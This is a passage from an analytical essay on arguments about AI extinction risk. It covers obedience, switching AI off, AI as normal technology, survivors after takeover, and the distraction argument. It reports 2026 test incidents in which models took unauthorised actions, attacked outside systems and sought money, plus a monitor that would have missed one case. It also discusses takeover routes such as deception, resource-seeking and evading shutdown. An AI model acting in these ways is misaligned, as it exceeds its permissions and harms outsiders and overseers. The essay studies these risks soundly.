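"It only does what it is told" can mean that AI pursues only the goals people give it, or that it does only things people have approved. The incidents contradict the second claim but are consistent with the first, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. The second claim matters more for safety, because an attack harms its victims just as much when the AI is pursuing an assigned goal.

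Better instructions would have helped, as the experiment with Opus 4.7 showed, but relying on them would require someone to anticipate every harmful shortcut. The problem can also occur without a faulty setup. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

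These findings may not generalise far, because the tests asked the models to attack computers and ran them without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. A sceptic could fairly call that progress on an engineering problem, but a 30 percent rate is still too high to call the newer models obedient.

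### "It has no feelings or motives"

Some people argue that a machine that feels no ambition, fear or resentment has no reason to take over, because people seize power out of those feelings.

People who answer this objection usually accept that AI feels nothing and appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals would serve almost any purpose. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and protecting one's goals from change. An AI that manages a port could have a reason to avoid being shut down without fearing death, if it works out that the port runs badly when its manager is offline.

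During the Mythos 5 incident, the model tried to get money to pay for something it needed for its next step. This is a small real example of a system seeking resources because they were useful for a task. It isn't an example of self-preservation, and Anthropic reports none in these incidents. The theory describes which steps would be useful to an AI. Whether real systems will take them is an empirical question, and experts are divided on it. In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

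A sceptic who argues that an AI system will want nothing can't also make the popular argument that the same system will want good things, because an AI that cares about people has motives. Melanie Mitchell made the second argument when she told El País that if people built a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Carl Franzen similarly expects a very intelligent AI to value humanity's existence.

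### "We can switch it off"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, responded to the idea of AI exterminating humanity by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He said they would then turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote of an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

Swoboda and colleagues combine such remarks into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

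1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent superintelligent AI from threatening their existence by making the right decisions along the way.

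The argument about resources comes from Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, who wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips. It would therefore want to keep them alive, just as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. On their view, an AI that killed humanity would also destroy itself unless machines could already run the entire economy.

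Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They define a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons that nobody had given it, copy itself to many places, or make itself so essential to power grids that shutting it down would be a disaster. They consider the decision not to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. Models have developed abilities that nobody predicted. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

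Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check its reasoning with some care. The paper's reply about the later checkpoints is less decisive than it looks, because it is true almost by definition. A superintelligence that can outthink people at everything can outthink them about the off switch. This won't persuade someone who doubts that such a system will ever exist.

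Another, simpler problem is that the argument concludes only that people *can* prevent the threat, while anyone who denies that AI will cause extinction needs to show that people *will* prevent it. Pinker's advice is sound, but people may not follow it.

Some human checks on AI do seem to be holding. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng pointed out that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch weapons autonomously. Ng could not see how AI would lead to extinction, but he did not reject AI risk in general. He listed bias, job losses and the concentration of power among its dangers.

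The 2026 incidents bear on Schmidt's question about noticing. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its records afterwards, and its first search missed one from January that it found in August. The assessment describes no resistance to being shut down, and one model attacked outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. People could have switched these models off at any moment, but they didn't know they had a reason to.

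Experts' confidence that people can turn AIs off also varies with whether they want AGI built. In Field's survey, those who thought humanity should never build AGI rated the statement that people can always turn AIs off 1.8 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4. Either group may have based its policy view on the evidence, or interpreted the evidence to fit its policy view.

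### "The real danger is people"

Many critics think that AI is dangerous mainly because people will use it carelessly or maliciously. This reason leaves more harms standing than any of the others, since surveillance, fraud and automated warfare are exactly what its supporters fear. Swoboda and colleagues call their version the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailty covers ignorance and carelessness as well as malice, and failures of groups as well as individuals:

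1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the existential risk.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing those frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover need few resources of their own.

Therefore, the argument concludes, such scenarios need few resources.

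Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because separate research groups could each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can answer that combining them without enough thought is itself a human failing. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the premise becomes trivial, and the advice to reduce frailty no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

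They also question the step from "this would help" to "little else is needed". To learn which failings matter most, researchers may have to study the takeover scenarios that, according to the argument, they should neglect. And people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a bad sign if safety depends on experts judging it correctly. In their view, the argument contains an important truth about regulation but doesn't justify its conclusion.

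That seems right, although the objections show only that the argument is incomplete. A defender could complete it by showing that work on human failings saves more lives per dollar. The argument is also narrower than the slogan, because its conclusion is about how to spend money and attention. A person could accept every premise and still believe that careless people might cause extinction with AI.

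Both sides can cite Anthropic's incidents. The models were connected to the internet because of a human error, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without it. But Anthropic also holds that a model should behave well when other protections fail. A model that is safe only when nobody makes a mistake is not very safe, because people will keep making them.

### AI as normal technology

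The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest current case that ordinary precautions will be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a "separate species". They offer this comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI.

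Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the reasoning most clearly in a September follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A new capability affects the world only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time, and a cleverer model doesn't remove the delays. In one survey, for example, 11 percent of American doctors asked chatbots for help with a diagnosis in 2023, and 12 percent in 2024. Because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, society has many chances to intervene.

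They argue that people can control AI without first making sure that it shares human values, by using external limits such as restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. They think this is not particularly hard. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they reject the premise that Swoboda and colleagues rely on to dismiss the off switch.

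Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny AI risk in general. They discuss the mental health problems that some chatbot users develop, and they expect larger effects on jobs than most economists do. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for the journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

#### Their replies to critics

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They replied in their guide that this would not lead to superintelligence, because a system can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement.

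Alexander also doubted their prediction that AI will never do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. He argued that there was no evolutionary reason for humans to be as good as possible at forecasting. They answer that he misunderstood what they mean by human ability, which includes the use of tools such as AI, so better AI would improve human performance too. This is a reasonable point about teams that use AI, but it is less reassuring if an AI is working against people who don't have an equally good one.

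*AI is not normal technology*, a later critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

#### How the case looks in late 2026

METR's time horizons are weak evidence against this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep advancing. They wrote in advance that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests of judgement and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks.

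Self-improvement is a harder test, because they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

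Research that moves twice as fast with AI's help makes it hard to defend the claim that AI is "nowhere close" to improving itself without limit, though it falls short of that. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but this finding concerns research inside a company. The bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe are mostly outside the company, in hospitals, courts and air traffic control.

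The security incidents fit their view less well. They hold that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but these models attacked outsiders during testing, before anyone had adopted them. Slow adoption does not protect against an AI that causes harm from inside the laboratory. The incidents also show how ordinary controls can fail, since somebody made a mistake with the obvious precaution of cutting the models off from the internet.

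Yet Anthropic also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents if it had used them, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the target was simulated. On this evidence, controlling an AI that doesn't share our values looks feasible, but harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

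### From weaker premises to the chance of extinction

Losing one reason to think AI won't kill everyone doesn't give someone a reason to think it will. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 20 percent chance of becoming capable enough to threaten humanity. If it does, she gives it a 10 percent chance of acting against people's wishes on a large scale, then a 10 percent chance of defeating every attempt to stop it, and then a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Multiplying these invented figures gives a one in 10,000 chance of extinction.

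The evidence from 2026 bears mainly on her first two figures. If it persuades her to raise them to 90 and 50 percent, her estimate of the chance of extinction rises to about one in 440. She should then be more than twenty times as worried as before, but she can still truthfully call extinction very unlikely.

But she may have to change her other figures too. A more capable AI is presumably harder to stop, and if she also raises the chance that people fail to stop it to 50 percent, the result is about one in 90. She can't use the incidents to decide whether to raise it, because the models in them weren't trying to escape control and some of them stopped when they got clear evidence of harm. Her last figure, the 5 percent, depends on how hard it is to kill people in every part of the world, and neither time horizons nor break-ins during security tests measure that.

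## Could AI cause a catastrophe and still leave survivors?

Someone who accepts that AI could seize control of the world can still deny that it would kill everyone. A war or a plague could be worse than any in history and still leave a few thousand people alive, and conquerors have seldom killed everyone they conquered. The claims that AI will stay too weak or too obedient are reasons to doubt extinction only because they are reasons to doubt a takeover, while the arguments about survivors concern what would happen after one.

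### Multiplying two chances

The chance that AI kills everyone by taking over is the chance that it takes over, multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if it does:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given takeover)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI takes over, and a 25 percent chance that everyone dies if it does. The chance that both happen is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 percent. Out of 100 possible futures, AI takes over in 20. Everyone dies in five of those, and at least some people live in the other 15.

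Two people can both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent and still give very different estimates for extinction. If Anna thinks a takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, she puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent. If Ben thinks it would have a 5 percent chance, he puts extinction at 1 percent. In a poll about extinction, Anna would probably look alarmed and Ben sceptical, even though they think AI is equally likely to defeat humanity.

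The second number applies only to futures in which AI has already taken over. The mistakes today's chatbots make are no reason to lower it, because a system that carried out its plans that badly would not have taken over.

A very high estimate of extinction from AI takeover requires both a very high chance of takeover and a very high chance that takeover would kill everyone, because the two are multiplied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, calls extinction "the default outcome" if they don't. Its research leaders put the chance at upward of 90 percent without an aggressive policy response. If nearly all of that risk comes from takeover, they must put both chances above 90 percent. A critic who persuaded them that a takeover had only a 25 percent chance of killing everyone would bring their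 estimate down to 25 percent at most, without disputing their view of how AI would take over.

The formula leaves out extinction without a takeover, for example through a weapon that people build with AI's help. Suppose everyone dies in 1 percent of the 80 futures in which AI doesn't take over. That adds 0.8 percentage points to each total, which raises Anna's estimate from 10 percent to 10.8 percent and nearly doubles Ben's, from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The more confident people are that somebody would survive a takeover, the more their total depends on extinction without one.

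### Numerous, scattered and useful

The physical case that some people would survive starts with the size of the human population. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people alive, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one in every two million.

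Some writers group catastrophes that leave few survivors with extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill "all or almost all" humans, so a disease that spared 800,000 people could count as omnicidal. A person who makes the "not extinction" objection could accept every scenario that leaves some survivors.

People also live in very different environments. According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all of them and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Humanity would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. The review still concludes that some possible catastrophes are too large for people to avoid or defend against.

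Living far apart protects people better against accidents than against an enemy. An AI that was trying to kill everyone might seek out the islands that a disease would happen to miss. The argument that humans are too numerous and spread out to all be killed is therefore strongest when the threat comes from careless or malicious people with AI tools, who would probably be unable to continue once society collapsed.

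Blake Richards and his colleagues point out that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, which is another reason to expect survivors. An AI might need a great many people, since skilled workers depend on farmers, doctors and teachers. But that need would protect people only until machines could do the work, and an AI that already controlled the world could spend decades building those machines. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect survivors in the first years after a takeover than a century later.

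An AI might also have no reason to kill the survivors. Once it controlled the resources it could use, a few million people in remote places might not get in its way. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that an artificial superintelligence could even have a selfish reason to spare humanity, if it saw more than a negligible chance of one day meeting other powerful observers, such as aliens or their AIs. The argument is ingenious, but nobody can test it, and it would be unwise to rely on it for humanity's survival.

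### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the physical argument. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, so they looked for one.

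They examined three dangers that people often consider existential and counted only the death of the entire species. A collapse of civilisation was not enough. They also set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings:

| Danger | Could AI use it to cause extinction? |
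|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way |
| Engineered pathogens | The team couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it was unclear |

In all three cases an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over key physical systems
3. the ability to keep running without human maintainers
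4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan

RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible in these scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it, and that even then they would have to overcome significant constraints. In Vermeer's summary, it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone.

RAND's report started from the hypothesis that AI can't cause extinction, and people who cite this as its result are misreading it. The report called the heating scenario a "potential falsification" of that hypothesis. It also warned that the survivors of one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next, so humanity could still die out after a disaster that left enough people to rebuild. The study does show that extinction takes far more than a single disaster, which is a useful correction to arguments that jump from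 "AI could start a nuclear war" to "AI could kill everyone".

No AI today comes near to meeting all four conditions. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. But the conditions would be easier to meet after a takeover. The AI would already control physical systems and would have got past human opposition, by deception or otherwise. It might still depend on people to maintain it, but it would have time to end that dependence. The main condition left would be the first, the objective, and RAND deliberately did not study what objectives an AI would have.

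In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch organisation that polled people about causes of extinction, objected that a future AI need not limit itself to three methods, and that taking power requires breaking people's ability to resist, not killing them all. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. The organisation argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

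One reader complained that the reply never describes a method RAND had missed. That is true, but the reply doesn't need one to show that RAND measured the wrong thing for this purpose, because killing everyone is much harder while governments and armies still work. But the Rotterdam example also supports the other side. The occupiers went on to murder most of the country's Jews, whom they wanted dead, and left most of the other inhabitants alive. Control makes extinction possible, but whether it happens depends on what the conqueror wants.

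### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors

RAND thought extinction implausible unless somebody intended it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think AI could cause extinction without anyone intending it. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

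If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, being scattered across the planet would do little to protect people. A side effect of planet-wide industry would reach every island and mountain valley by changing the land, air or sunlight that everyone depends on. Their argument could still hold even if RAND's finding is correct, because RAND considered an AI that uses particular dangers to kill people, while they are thinking of one that has already won and is building whatever serves its goals.

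Their second reason is that an AI might kill people to remove a threat. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asked why an AI would "leave clever antagonists at your rear", and mentioned that people might build other AIs. This explains mass killing better than it explains extinction. To prevent rival AIs, the AI would have to stop people from making advanced computer chips, but a few thousand survivors without electricity couldn't make any.

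*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, responds to the argument that AI would need us. It argues that healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and gives the example of chess, where a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. This is a reasonable reply about a superintelligence with advanced machines, but it doesn't show that the first AI able to take over would have those machines.

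Another page from If Anyone Builds It, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, discusses how horses survived after technology took over their work. Their population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, but some were still useful, and people kept others because they loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither usefulness nor affection to protect humans, since a superintelligence would find better uses for the matter and energy people need, and would be unlikely to care about people even slightly.

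An 80 percent fall in the human population would kill 6.4 billion people, which the page rightly says would be the worst thing in human history, but 1.6 billion would survive. The horse analogy therefore fits a catastrophe with survivors better than it fits extinction. The case for extinction depends on the claim that AI won't care about us at all.

#### If sparing people costs almost nothing

That claim matters because an AI with the resources of the solar system would have to give up very little to spare humanity. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

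*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that an AI would not have a reason to preserve humans just because doing so would take few resources. Keeping a pile of 41 stones at home would take you almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't do it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77.18 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77.18.

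The Arnault comparison is weaker than it looks, because he has a good reason to refuse any one stranger. Giving $77.18 to everyone on Earth would cost more than $600 billion, which he doesn't have. Humanity would be asking for the Earth's sunlight only once. The stones are a better example, because they show that if the AI has no motive to spare humanity, it hardly matters how little it would lose by doing so. But if it has even a very weak motive, the small size of that loss matters a great deal.

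### Greenblatt's 25 percent

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates how likely human extinction would be if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if those AIs had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he finds it implausible that extinction is overwhelmingly likely, and guesses that a takeover would cause it about 25 percent of the time.

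Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive while the AIs expand industry would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to accept this. They might care a little about people, or expect others, such as aliens they meet later, to reward them for keeping people alive.

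He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive to spare humanity would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to wait a month, or several might be racing one another. They might also never act on so minor a priority, just as people often neglect their own small good intentions. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives about 70 percent. He raises this to about a 75 percent chance that most people would survive the growth, because some AIs might care much more than slightly and others might not want to grow quickly.

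In the remaining 25 percent, a large fraction of humanity dies, but not always everyone. Greenblatt also considers deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that positively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| Taking power and keeping it | 5% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% |

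Together these account for roughly his 25 percent. If some people survive, he expects about 35 percent of humanity to die on average. Across all takeovers, the average is about half the people then alive, or four billion deaths at today's population.

Some futures that count as survival are bleak. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might hold them in a shelter while it destroyed the living world outside. He also counts people who agree to become digital copies as alive. Anyone who thinks a copy is not a living human should estimate a higher chance of extinction than he does.

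Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative and his notes "pretty low-effort", so his figures are most useful for finding out which assumption matters most. That is clearly the 85 percent chance that AI would care at least a little. One reader shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing 85 percent with 15 lowers the chance that a slight motive both exists and is enough from about 70 percent to about 12.

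The reader argued that making an AI care about people for their own sake is very difficult, and that developers who had managed it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This is a serious objection, because takeover happens only if their attempts to shape the AI's goals have failed. But those attempts could fail partly, and a system trained to value people might end up with a weak concern for them that its other goals usually outweigh. Some of the Claude models in the 2026 security incidents behaved a little like this, stopping only when the evidence of harm was clear. Nobody knows whether a concern of that strength would appear in a far more capable system, or whether it would last.

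Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change most people's decisions. Whether an AI takeover had a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, people would still lose control of their future, and a great many would probably die.

### Alive but without influence

A catastrophe can count as existential even if nobody dies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power.

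The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people, though imperfectly. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the bigger reason, on this argument, is that none of these systems can work without people. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for labour takes about 60 percent. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

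AI could remove this dependence on people one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better machines will beat one that doesn't, and an army or ministry faces the same pressure from its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue. Those governments need less from their citizens, who tend to have less say as a result. A state funded by AI profits would need its citizens even less, and it could use AI to predict and suppress protests.

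Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. The claims that AI only does what it is told and that it would have no motive to kill us therefore don't rule out this danger.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or payments from the state, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could lead to extinction even if no AI aimed for it.

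Relative disempowerment is the harder case for someone who denies that AI could cause extinction, because everyone might live well. Kulveit and colleagues still call it an existential catastrophe because, even if life never became worse than it is now, humanity would have permanently lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

Whether a future with survivors counts as a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity around could give people the best lives possible with the resources it set aside for them, and that people could still make their own decisions. Some people would prefer such a life to their present one. Someone who judges the future by how well its inhabitants live could reasonably deny that this is a catastrophe, but someone who judges it by what humanity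 might otherwise have become could not.

There is also a factual dispute about whether people would let it happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the slide, such as political movements against AI. He thinks this makes them unlikely to unfold as described.

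Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. For example, if the state supported citizens whom AI had put out of work, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This explains why resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. History partly supports Jedlička. Strikes and revolts have worked largely because employers and rulers needed the people who took part, so resistance to AI has a better chance while that is still true. His alternative is not very comforting either, since he expects major social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives.

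### Where the probability goes

Thinking that an AI takeover is less likely to kill everyone is not a reason to think a takeover is less likely. Anna and Ben both expect AI to take over in 20 out of 100 possible futures. Anna expects survivors in ten of them, and Ben expects survivors in 19. People have lost control of the world in all of those futures, and Greenblatt's figures imply that a large number of people are dead in most of them.

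The table below assumes a population of eight billion, a 20 percent chance of takeover, and Greenblatt's average of 35 percent of people killed when some survive. The last column gives expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each outcome by the probability of that outcome.

| Chance that everyone dies, given takeover | Extinction | Takeover with survivors | Expected deaths |
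|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Anna) | 10% | 10% | 1.08 billion |
| 25% (Greenblatt) | 5% | 15% | 820 million |
| 5% (Ben) | 1% | 19% | 612 million |
| 0% (extinction is impossible) | 0% | 20% | 560 million |

Anna thinks extinction is ten times as likely as Ben does, but her expected death toll is less than twice his. Someone certain that AI could never kill everyone would still have an expected toll of 560 million. These totals depend heavily on the 35 percent figure, which is a guess, and they cover only people already alive. Anyone who also counts future generations will care much more about the difference between extinction and survival, at least if the survivors have a chance of recovering. If the survivors live under permanent AI rule, much of that difference may disappear.

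The case that some people would survive is strong enough to make extinction much less likely than takeover. But anyone who concludes that the overall risk is low has to argue that the chance of takeover is below 20 percent. AI's need for human workers may support that argument, because the people who run power stations have something to bargain with. The fact that people live on every continent doesn't make takeover less likely.

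## Does worry about extinction crowd out worry about other harms?

Some critics object less to the claim that AI could kill everyone than to how much time people spend discussing it. They say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from biased software, fake videos, exploited workers and the growing power of a few companies. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. It resembles "other priorities", the most common reason in Rethink Priorities' survey, but respondents there tended to bring up nuclear war or climate change, while the Distraction Argument is mostly about other problems caused by AI.

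Whether AI could cause extinction is a separate question from whether talking about it distracts people from other harms. Warnings about extinction might distract people whether or not the warnings are correct.

### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, replied with three of her co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter ignored the theft of data and exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also worried that people who imagine "powerful digital minds"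 may blame the machine for what the company that built it has done.

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published that June, made two objections to doomsday talk. The first was that presenting AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second was that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial added that the race to build military AI raises the risk of a catastrophic war, so in the editors' view doomsday talk could make such a war more likely. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

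Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, accused AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the CAIS statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which Bruce Schneier endorsed. They accept that recent progress may have made it more likely that a future AI will wipe out humanity, but deny that preventing this is a global priority, because a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argue that if the signatories think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories don't think so, the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, and harms that are already happening should come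 first.

Lazar and colleagues also argue that a "rogue human" using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They fear that rules designed for rogue AI would be the wrong kind of regulation, because they suspect such rules would strengthen the companies that propose them. This concern is in some tension with that of Nature's editors, who feared that talk of extinction would lead to too little regulation.

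Their dilemma leaves out some possibilities. The head of an AI company might believe the danger is close but expect a less careful rival to take over if the company stopped alone. A distant danger can also need work now if the work will take a long time. Fewer people now share their assumption that runaway AI is "a way off yet", since some AI researchers see a substantial chance of human extinction within ten years.

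Still, much of their case does not depend on whether worry about extinction distracts people from other harms. They think present harms deserve more weight either way, and they argue that institutions that learn to handle today's AI will be better prepared for whatever comes next.

People who hold the Distraction Argument therefore disagree about extinction. Gebru and her co-authors treat it as fantasy, while Lazar and colleagues leave the possibility open. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords took a position in between. The Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, but did not rule out catastrophe.

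### A formal version

Swoboda and colleagues turn the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment
   - technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
   - political leaders focus their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet
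2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, discussion of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To test the premises, they ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did rise, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent among the signatories of the CAIS statement, but academics and many others signed it too. The tobacco and energy industries gained influence over policy while playing down the risks of their products, so AI executives don't need to talk about extinction to be powerful.

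They also doubt that companies steer the conversation towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Politicians have also acted on current harms. The governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

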